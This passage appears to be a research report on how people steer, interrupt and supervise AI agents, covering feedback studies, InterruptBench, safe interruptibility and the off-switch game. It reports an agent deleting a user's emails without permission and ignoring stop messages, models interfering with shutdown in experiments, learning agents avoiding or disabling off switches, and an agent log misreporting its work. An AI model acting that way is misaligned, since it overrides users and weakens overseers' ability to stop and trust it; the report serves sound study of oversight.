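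The results show that more feedback can make work worse even when the person giving it knows exactly what they want, though these agents are old by the standards of late 2026 and travel planning is one narrow task. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) similarly found, across 1,482 sessions with simulated teams, that adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated them. Giving teams a shared memory and having a designated member approve selected actions improved the results, most clearly in teams of three.

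### What happens when real people work with agents

Real users bring knowledge that no experimenter has scripted for them, but they also get tired and make mistakes. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who had the option of using agents clearly outperformed agents working alone on office tasks at every level of difficulty. But the experts could also do as much of the work by hand as they liked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from steering an agent.

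Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. Of 692 agent outputs the researchers could follow, the professionals used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15%. One architect kept the zoning in Claude's proposed floor plan but rebuilt the walls to fix how people would move through the lobby. The professionals made many such changes in other software, where the agent couldn't observe them.

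About a third of the agents' work therefore didn't satisfy a professional without changes. The recordings don't show whether every change was an improvement, or what the agent would have delivered with no one involved. Professionals were less satisfied with the collaboration in sessions where they and the agent did more at the same time, which slightly supports leaving an agent alone for a while. But the correlation was weak (−0.24), and harder problems might have caused both the simultaneous work and the lower satisfaction.

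The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic develops Claude Code and has an interest in showing that it rewards skilled workers rather than replacing them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

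A model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task. An accountant who has never used Python could rate as an expert by stating exactly which rules a script must enforce and noticing when the script got an unusual case wrong. Another rating covered whether the session succeeded, and Anthropic counted a success as verified if there was hard evidence such as passing tests. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupation group.

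| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users. Knowing how to program mattered less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Experts also intervened less often relative to the work done, with each message leading to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

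The figures for sessions that ran into trouble suggest that expert feedback improves an agent's work, but they don't prove it. Anthropic didn't separate what users wrote at the start from what they added later, so good initial instructions could account for much of the difference. The ratings may also influence each other. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, so a user may look less expert because the session is going badly. Anthropic also had no record of how Claude would have done alone on the same tasks.

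In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people with different levels of experience watched a robot explore and redirected it when they saw fit. A simulation then calculated how much area the robot would cover. Experienced operators generally improved on what the robot achieved alone. Novices made no significant difference overall, and some made the result worse. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without help. These results agree with the 2024 meta-analysis that feedback helps when the person giving it is better at the task than the machine.

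### Which human contributions will last?

People can correct an agent's errors, supply private knowledge, change what they want and make value judgments. The people who tried Magentic-UI did several of these within an hour. One had to correct the agent because it chose Monday prices after being told to look at the weekend. For another, the agent assumed that the user didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price of aquarium tickets. Mozannar and colleagues note that a better model could remove some reasons for stepping in, such as errors and delays, but that people also stepped in because they wanted to make decisions themselves or explore something that interested them.

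**Error correction** by users should become less common. An agent that reads the instructions properly doesn't need a person to correct mistakes such as treating Monday as part of the weekend. Software can also do some of the correcting. In *Wink* (2026), a live trial of automatic self-correction for coding agents, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the system was on. The reduction was small, but it came from changing the software around the agent, not the user.

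Even high-level guidance can be error correction. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in one long research project. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People intervened only on strategy, for instance by telling it to try new structures when its progress had levelled off. A more capable agent might notice that it was stuck and make the same change on its own.

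The user's remark in the customer-records example may belong here too. The agent didn't consider that people in the same household can share a phone number, but this is common knowledge, and a better model might think of it unprompted.

**Private knowledge** is different, because a more capable model would still lack the information. Suppose two rows in the customer table both say "J. Novak", with the same address and phone number and no date of birth. The user knows the family, and knows that one row is for Jana and the other for her son Jakub. But the table would look the same if Jana had registered twice. From the table alone, any model, however capable, could only estimate which was more likely.

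*Networked Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a model can only be superhuman if it has access to all the variables, and that only the expert knows some of them. An expert doesn't make the answer more accurate if the model can observe everything relevant and already finds the best answer, which Thinking Machines Lab concedes may happen in chess and mathematics.

Private knowledge can still shrink for other reasons. If the company gives the agent access to old invoices, the agent may find one addressed to Jakub. Private knowledge also doesn't always require live feedback. The user couldn't have listed every such family beforehand, but a good agent could set the uncertain pairs aside and ask about them all at the end. The user's knowledge would be just as useful, and nobody would have to watch the merge. Live feedback is needed mainly when the answer affects the rest of the work,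 as it would if the agent used the merged records to decide what to do next.

Better models won't necessarily reduce the need for feedback about **changed wishes**, either. Halfway through the merge, the user may learn that marketing now wants one record per household. The agent has made no mistake, and it couldn't have learned this earlier because marketing hadn't decided yet. But a faster agent leaves less time for people to change their minds while it is working. If the merge takes two minutes, the user will probably hear from marketing afterwards and run it again, which is easy if the original rows still exist.

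**Value judgments** may be the most durable contribution of human feedback. The company has to decide how many duplicates it would leave in the table to avoid merging the records of two different people. A model might predict this choice very accurately, but the company is responsible for its customers and can choose differently from the prediction. It can make many such choices in advance, for instance by setting a rule for doubtful cases. Others become apparent only when someone sees how the rule affects a particular customer.

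Better models will probably reduce the feedback that an average task needs, while leaving some tasks in which a single remark determines whether the result is good. The published figures can't show how fast this is happening, because they mostly count interventions without separating the kinds. Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy in Claude Code, for instance, put missing context and corrections in a single category. Anthropic suggests watching whether users' expertise starts to make less difference to success, which may mean that models are supplying the judgment that users now bring.

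### An experiment that would settle the question

To measure the value of live feedback, researchers would need to assign people at random to different amounts of it. Participants could bring real tasks from their own jobs, as in Kolab, so that they had real private knowledge. Each would write instructions for the agent before learning which group the task was in:

- Live steering: the participant can watch the agent and give feedback at any time.
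- Review at the end: the participant sees only the finished work and can send it back with corrections.
- No contact: the agent's first finished version is final.

The participant, along with experts who didn't know which group the result came from, would grade each result, and the researchers would record how much time the participant spent. Some participants would also do comparable tasks without an agent. The researchers would repeat the study with each new generation of models.

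If live steering produced better results than review at the end for the same amount of human time, that would support building systems for continuous collaboration. If the two worked equally well and both were better than no human input, feedback would still help, but people could give it after the agent had finished. If the advantage of live steering shrank with each generation of models, it had probably helped mainly by correcting errors.

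No one appears to have published such an experiment, and the time required may be one reason. To reliably detect a rise in success from 50% to 60%, each group would need nearly 400 tasks. If steering took two hours per task, the steered group alone would take almost 800 hours of professionals' time to test a single generation of models. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a lab can't by itself measure what people and machines accomplish together, and that every organisation has to judge this for itself.

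A company could cheaply measure part of the effect of collaboration by rerunning a random selection of finished tasks with the agent alone or the person alone, as Khosravi and Huo propose. The company first predicts how each task would have gone without the collaboration, then uses the reruns to correct the predictions. If it reruns one task in five, each of these corrections counts five times. Rerunning the agent alone takes only computing time, so a company could do that often and ask its experts to redo fewer tasks. The agent would have to start from the original data and instructions, without any of the user's feedback from the first run.

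The company would also have to record what each intervention contributed. Otherwise, if the average stayed steady, the company could miss that users had stopped correcting errors and were spending that time on decisions only they could make.

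## Does the system take a correction, and does it stop when told?

Feedback during a task can improve the result only if it changes what the agent does. When a user steers an agent, the correction goes to the model, which has to read it, understand it and choose different actions. An enforced stop instead acts through the harness, which cancels the running action or stops calling the model, regardless of what the model would have done next.

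Whether an agent stops when told to depends on how the harness handles the instruction. If the user presses a stop button that the harness enforces, the agent halts. If the user types "stop" into a chat and the harness passes it to the model as ordinary text, the agent halts only if the model reads the message in time and follows it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into this difference with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts. She described the incident in a post that ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* dates to 23 February 2026. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*,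 it trashed and archived hundreds of them without asking. She replied "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", according to Root.cz's Czech report *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

Yue explained that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the most text a model can consider at once. OpenClaw then condensed the earlier text to make room, a process developers call compaction, and lost her instruction to wait.

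Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why Yue's later messages failed to stop it. They may have waited in a queue behind a running action, or the model may have read them and carried on. The news reports rely on her posts and screenshots, which don't settle the question. The Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that readers told her a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If they were right, sending just that word would have forced the agent to stop, while her longer messages probably reached only the model.

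Afterwards, the agent updated a memory file that survives compaction, adding a rule about getting approval. The rule will last longer than a chat message, but it still only works if the model follows it. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to the mailbox, her emails would have been safe even after the model lost every instruction. In some laboratory experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason not to rely on a stop that needs the model's cooperation.

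### What an enforced stop leaves behind

A harness can only stop what it controls. Killing the processes on Yue's computer stopped the deletions, presumably because the agent was sending them from there in batches. If it had sent the mail provider a single request to empty the whole inbox, the provider could have kept deleting messages even after she switched her computer off.

The same can happen in the customer-records example if the agent starts the merge program on the company's database server and the user then presses stop on a laptop. The harness ends the agent's cycle, but the program doesn't depend on the laptop and keeps merging. The harness can end the program too only if it has recorded which programs the agent started and where, and has permission to end them.

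Ending the program abruptly can also leave two rows half merged, which is not the safe state that Article 14 requires. A database can partly prevent this with transactions, which are groups of changes that it makes either completely or not at all. If each merge is its own transaction, a stop leaves every pair of rows either merged or untouched. If the whole run is one transaction, a stop before the end restores all 50,000 rows, but the company loses the correct merges too.

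A transaction covers only the database, so it can't take back emails the agent has already sent to customers about their merged accounts. The harness could avoid this by holding all outgoing messages until someone accepts the finished table.

A voice assistant can keep talking after it should have stopped. Zhang's *Thoughts on Thinking Machine's Interaction Model* describes a home-made assistant that combines a fast speech model with Claude Code. When a timer ran out during a trivia game, the assistant announced that time was up but then went on with the game, because it still had audio waiting to play.

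Stopping a program immediately isn't always safest, because a program halfway through a merge may need only a moment to finish it. Many server tools therefore signal a program to exit and kill it only if it is still running some seconds later. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper on learning agents, Orseau and Armstrong discuss interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. They would want the agent to prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does little damage, and they think this may need a completely different solution from the one they propose in the paper.

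### InterruptBench: corrections during web tasks

Often the user wants the agent to carry on, but differently. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents adapt to such changes. It has 165 tasks on five realistic websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's management system and a map. The agent works through each task by clicking and typing, and a program checks whether it succeeded.

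For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the request so that something was wrong with it, and wrote a message from the user to put it right. There are three kinds of message:

- An addition supplies a detail that the request left out.
- A revision corrects a mistake in the request.
- A retraction removes a requirement that the user doesn't need.

The rewritten request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the original answer still applies. Zou and colleagues reviewed every message by hand to check that the agent needed it.

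The agent first attempts the whole task with the faulty request. The researchers then replay that attempt up to 60% of its actions, insert the user's message and let the agent continue from there. They measure the result with a success curve:

SR(k) = the number of tasks completed within k actions of the interruption ÷ the total number of tasks

In one task, the user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University takes longer and by how much. The agent has already entered a starting point in the map and requested a route when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it updates the starting point, has the map recalculate the routes and then answers.

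For additions, Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions of the message and 55% within 30. Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's mid-sized model, went from about 40% to 44%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Completion rates for the other types of message also leveled off after about 10 actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely did so later.

The table below gives the final success rates, calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the agent never received the message.

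| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The agents clearly used the messages. On tasks with revisions, almost none of the models could succeed without the correction, and Opus's success rate rose from 2% to 54% with it. The retractions are a weaker test because Opus solved 30% of those tasks without the message that it could drop a requirement, so some of the messages were less necessary than the researchers intended.

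A message occasionally caused a model to fail a task that it had completed without the message. This happened to each model on one to five tasks with additions and on five to ten with retractions. In the four tasks where an addition caused Sonnet to fail, it took an average of about 22 extra actions, so a user might have watched it work for some time before discovering that the correction had made things worse.

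InterruptBench's messages are easier for agents to handle than many real corrections would be. The harness delivers each message between two actions, so the agent never has to wait for a long-running program. Zou and colleagues also designed the messages to add information without invalidating the agent's progress. In the customer-records example, the agent would have to find and undo the wrong merges it had already made. The benchmark doesn't test that, and none of its messages tells the agent to stop.

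### Do more capable models take corrections better?

Among Anthropic's models, the largest did best and the smallest did worst, which fits the claim that interactivity grows with capability. But a stronger model would also do better at these tasks without an interruption. To separate the ability to handle interruptions from the ability to do the tasks, the researchers would have needed runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start, and they report none.

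The published success rates fit both a case where Opus and Haiku are about equally good at taking corrections and one where Haiku is much worse. If Opus would complete 60% of the tasks with the complete request and Haiku 42%, then getting the information late lowered Opus's rate by five percentage points and Haiku's by four, and the two would be about equally good. If both would complete 60%, Haiku would be much worse.

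Varying the time of the interruption gives better evidence, because the tasks and the information stay the same. When the message came after 20% of the original run, Opus and Sonnet both completed 47% of the tasks. When it came after 80%, Opus completed 57% and Sonnet 42%. If Opus were simply better at using websites, it should also have led after the early message. Zou and colleagues suggest that large models can reuse and repair work they have already done, while smaller ones are hampered by it. They report the same decline for Haiku and DeepSeek, but most of the figures for those two models are identical, even for individual websites. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison rests mainly on Opus and Sonnet.

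In another experiment, however, the gap between models was much smaller. The researchers gave the agent a request with several faults and corrected them in up to three messages of different kinds. After all three, Opus completed 41.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 41.2% and Haiku 38.8%. Opus led Haiku by only three points, compared with 17 after a single addition. DeepSeek fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message. Zou and colleagues interpret this as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is one task out of 165.

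All six models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published InterruptBench results for newer ones. The models are all turn-based and ran in the same harness, so whatever caused the differences between them, a model can evidently get better at using corrections without the built-in interactivity that Thinking Machines Lab proposes.

The harness may also matter. Zhang reports that the coding tool Open Code changes course when given directions during a task, while Claude Code "just doesn't listen to me". This is one user's impression, not a controlled comparison. Zhang argues that a better model and a more adaptive harness are two ways to reach the same goal, and disagrees with Thinking Machines Lab's view that interactivity has to be part of the model.

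### Interruptions during reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes for several minutes, before it acts or answers. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when a person interrupts this reasoning. They had each model work through a problem once to measure the length of its reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted an instruction and let the model continue.

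The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and programming. The main tests used three models whose weights are public, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, because companies don't let outsiders edit the reasoning of their closed models. The researchers found a different kind of failure for each kind of interruption:

| Instruction | What often went wrong | The researchers' name for it |
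|---|---|---|
| Answer now | The model continued its reasoning inside the answer, which became up to ten times longer | Reasoning leakage |
| Answer faster | The model broke off its reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer; accuracy fell by up to 30% | Panic |
| The problem has changed | The model questioned the new information and often kept working on the old problem; accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late | Self-doubt |

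Because of reasoning leakage, a model can appear to obey a stop while it keeps working. In the programming tasks, the model often kept reasoning in the comments, which are notes for human readers, even when the researchers forced it to begin its answer with code. A harness could limit the length of the answer, but that might cut off the program before the end.

Panic was most common when the instruction came early. On competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of runs when the researchers told it to hurry 30% of the way through, but in fewer than 5% when they did so at 90%. In a comparison of two model sizes, GPT-OSS-120B panicked 52.8% of the time and the 20B version 30.7%, although the larger model had less reasoning leakage.

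In one example of self-doubt, a programming problem says that a jury awards scores from 0 to y, and the user then corrects the lower limit to 1. The model rereads the original problem, which gives a different range, and alternates between the two. The researchers had told the models at the start to expect updates, but this still happened. They got better results by adding a few sentences after the update, in the model's own voice, saying that the update came from the user and that the model needed to revise its reasoning. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics tests and reduced it on the harder tasks. So in those easier cases, the models could use the new information but hadn't treated it as reliable.

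Some doubt is useful in an agent that reads web pages and emails, because an attacker can write text there that looks like an instruction from the user. Tom's Hardware mentions this danger in connection with Yue's inbox. An agent that accepted every apparent instruction would be easy to correct but also easy to hijack. The harness can help by marking the user's messages in a way that a web page can't imitate. Orseau and Armstrong similarly suggest that a stop order could carry a digital signature, so that not just anyone can interrupt the agent.

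When a model accepted an update, continuing usually took less reasoning than starting again. In the programming tasks with the added sentences, GPT-OSS-20B did at most 10% more reasoning than it would have done without an update.

These results partly support the claim about capability. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics. The smallest struggled with updates even on simple problems, while the other two responded appropriately. But size made no notable difference to how the Qwen3 models handled instructions to hurry, and the larger GPT-OSS model did worse than the smaller one.

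The study also differs from how people steer most agents today. It delivers corrections in the middle of the model's reasoning, while Claude Code and OpenAI's steering feature wait until the model finishes a pass. The failures show what developers might face if they tried to shorten that wait. The tests involved no tools or websites, and they included a closed model only indirectly. The researchers switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's own reasoning and had it write its steps into its answer instead. They saw all three kinds of failure, but they caution that this doesn't measure how the model normally reasons.

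### Can an agent learn to avoid interruptions?

The models in these tests had nothing to gain by ignoring the user, but an agent that learns from rewards might. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. If it could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that too, because being shut down reduces its reward.

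Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In their formal version, an interruption takes effect with a probability that starts below 1 and rises towards it, because a robot that people always stopped in the same place could never learn what lies beyond.

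They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own actions, not as an event in its surroundings. The robot "chooses" to shut down because the designers have overridden its choice. Whether this distorts what it learns depends on how it updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard methods differ in a single term:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the best action available next
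- Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the action the agent actually takes next

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Ignoring γ for simplicity, Q-learning values going outside at 1, however often a person has forced the robot to shut down, because it uses the best available action. Sarsa uses the action the robot took. After many trips, half of them in the rain, its estimate settles around 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting boxes.

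Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a more exact example. The best behaviour is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 when interruptions take effect at least half the time. Another behaviour avoids the place where interruptions happen and is always worth 1.8, and Sarsa settles on that one. The remedy is to have Sarsa calculate its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the one the person forced on it.

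The proofs concern what an agent learns in the long run, and they assume that its designers have specified the right rewards. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether every learning method can easily be made safe in this way. Their example is policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models with rewards, so the results for Q-learning don't automatically apply to today's agents.

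### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped, so if a person stops it from going out in the rain today, it will go out in the rain again tomorrow. But people usually have a reason for stopping a machine, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that uses the person's decision as information.

The robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the person, who knows which it is:

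- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one, so the expected value is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = +2.

The robot therefore does best to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, it gains nothing by waiting.

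The result also depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In the numerical example, a person who answered at random would allow half of the bad actions and block half of the good ones. Waiting for that answer would be worth −0.5, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the action were worth +6 or −4 instead, waiting for a random answer would be worth 0.5 and acting at once would be worth 1, so the robot would do better to bypass the person.

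*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the theory to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. But the robot's willingness to wait still depends on its beliefs about the person, whereas an enforced stop works whatever the robot believes. A very capable agent might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user is a poor judge.

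### What if the person doesn't answer in time?

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the person's answer. Many agents don't, and a person on the loop has to step in before the action happens. The following extension of the game is this report's own. Suppose the action is again worth +4 or −6 with equal chance, but it goes ahead unless the person answers in time, which happens with probability q. A timely answer makes the expected value +2, and silence leaves it at −1:

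Value of deferring = 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

Deferring is still better than acting at once whenever there is any chance of an answer. But it beats switching off only if 3q − 1 > 0, where q is the probability that the person answers in time, so q must be greater than one third. Below that, the agent shouldn't start the action, even though the person would decide perfectly if they got the chance. In practice, q depends partly on how quickly people notice a problem and react.

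The designer can remove this threshold by having the harness cancel the action when nobody answers. Deferring is then worth 2q, which is never less than 0. Suppose the agent in the customer-records example proposes a doubtful merge with these values, and a busy user answers only one prompt in five before the deadline. The expected value of deferring is −0.4 if the merge goes ahead by default and +0.4 if the harness skips it by default.

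Going ahead is sometimes the better default. If the merge were equally likely to be worth +6 or −4, going ahead without an answer would be worth +1 on average. If the user replies with probability q, going ahead by default would be worth 1 + 2q and cancelling by default would be worth 3q, so a harness that cancelled would lose an average of 1 each time the user didn't reply.

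## Can people follow what the system is doing?

A user may fail to answer an agent in time because they are still reading its output. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens a second, or 750 words at about 0.75 words per token. *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates that adults read about 238 words a minute on average, or four a second, so the model writes roughly 190 times faster than a person reads. At 100 tokens a second, it would still be about 19 times faster. The user could read everything as it appeared only if the model wrote no more than about five tokens a second.

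Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools to finish. But even if a model that fast wrote for only six minutes of an hour's run, it would produce 270,000 words, which would take about 19 hours to read. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they don't always read the reasoning that agents display, because there is too much of it or it takes too much time or attention. One said that following it too closely turns a person from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

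A user can read a 300-word summary in just over a minute, but will only find the mistake if the summary reveals it. In the customer-records example, the agent might report that it merged 10,000 pairs of records that shared an email address or phone number. That would be accurate, but wouldn't reveal that one pair was a mother and her son. Adding that 250 of the pairs had different first names would give the user a reason to check, but an agent able to recognize this as a warning sign might not have made the mistake.

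### How many agents can one person supervise?

Many people now run several agents at once, which divides their attention further. Researchers who study robots measure the limit as fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise at once without leaving any of them waiting. Olsen and Goodrich, and later Crandall and colleagues, estimated it like this:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

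Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long it then needs attention. If an agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the person has time to give five other agents two minutes each while it works. The fan-out, or the number of such agents one person can manage, is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6.

Measured values for robots are similar or smaller. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task and found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots. They expected this number to depend heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't in a simulated search-and-rescue task. By the formula, each planning robot took up about 43% of the person's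 time and each of the others about 60%, so greater autonomy lets one person supervise more machines.

The simple formula assumes that each agent needs attention just when the person becomes free. Later versions also count the time agents spend waiting and the time the person needs to remember what each one was doing. If the times in the example varied randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory, each of the six agents would wait nearly three minutes on average for the person, who would still be idle about a fifth of the time. If the person needs a minute to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time rises to three minutes and the fan-out falls from 6 to about 4.3.

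Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once in September 2026. At six agents per person, supervising them would take 5,000 people, or about 6,900 if each person needed the extra minute. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the agents' real neglect and interaction times could be very different. Adding people also creates problems. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) notes that several operators can divide a large group of robots between them, but may cooperate badly, share the work unevenly or differ in how much they know about what is happening.

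A deeper problem with applying the formula to agents is that nobody may know the neglect time. A robot that needs help often stops or visibly drives the wrong way, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can keep producing plausible work. If the agent in the customer-records example ran for an hour without asking anything and then got two minutes of attention, the formula would give a fan-out of 31. But the agent may start combining families in the first batch, in which case it needs attention long before it asks for any, and its real neglect time is shorter than an hour.

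The interaction time is just as uncertain, because two minutes may not be enough to find a mistake. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents open in parallel terminal windows, about as many as the formula allows. The arrangement works, but Adomaitis calls it a remarkably poor interface because the person using it can't really see what the agents are doing or how a decision in one window affects the work in another.

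### Do people notice an agent's mistakes?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can follow what Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, is doing. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

The first study used the prototype's existing display, which lists the agent's steps along with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. In another task,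 a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Another saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and trusted it anyway.

In the second study, participants judged whether the answer to a finished task was correct. They could also reply that there wasn't enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. They used three new displays, each of which linked to annotated screenshots:

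| Display | What it shows | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written justification with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

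Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page. The specification directs attention to the answer instead, but several participants found it hard to connect the specification to what the agent had done. Each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the results.

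For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full log and compared this new display with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one.

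The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before. With so few participants, the display may not have saved any time, and the rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. A plausible cause of the rise is that the checklist repeated the agent's errors and made them look verified. The researchers had prepared it by hand from the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, participants saw a green tick next to it.

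A larger experiment also found that people missed errors while feeling confident. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the tests that participants had to run in another two, and passed those tests but contained a defect in the last two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants readily noticed the failures that the tests exposed, but fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the tests missed, or 39%. After missing a defect, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

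They had not simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests. The checks failed at different points:

1. In 40 cases, the participant checked something that the task specifically required. In most of the others, they reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code.
2. In 35 of those 40 cases, the check produced evidence of the defect.
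3. In 30, the participant understood the evidence.
4. In 26, they fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more after less targeted checks.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Repeating the supplied example might not reveal the error. The participant had to think of testing a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

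Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. How often participants used agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that practice at delegating doesn't by itself teach people to supervise. Time mattered more, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairs. If an agent that can work alone for 10 minutes needs 11 minutes of attention instead of two, the number of such agents one person can supervise at once drops from six to about two.

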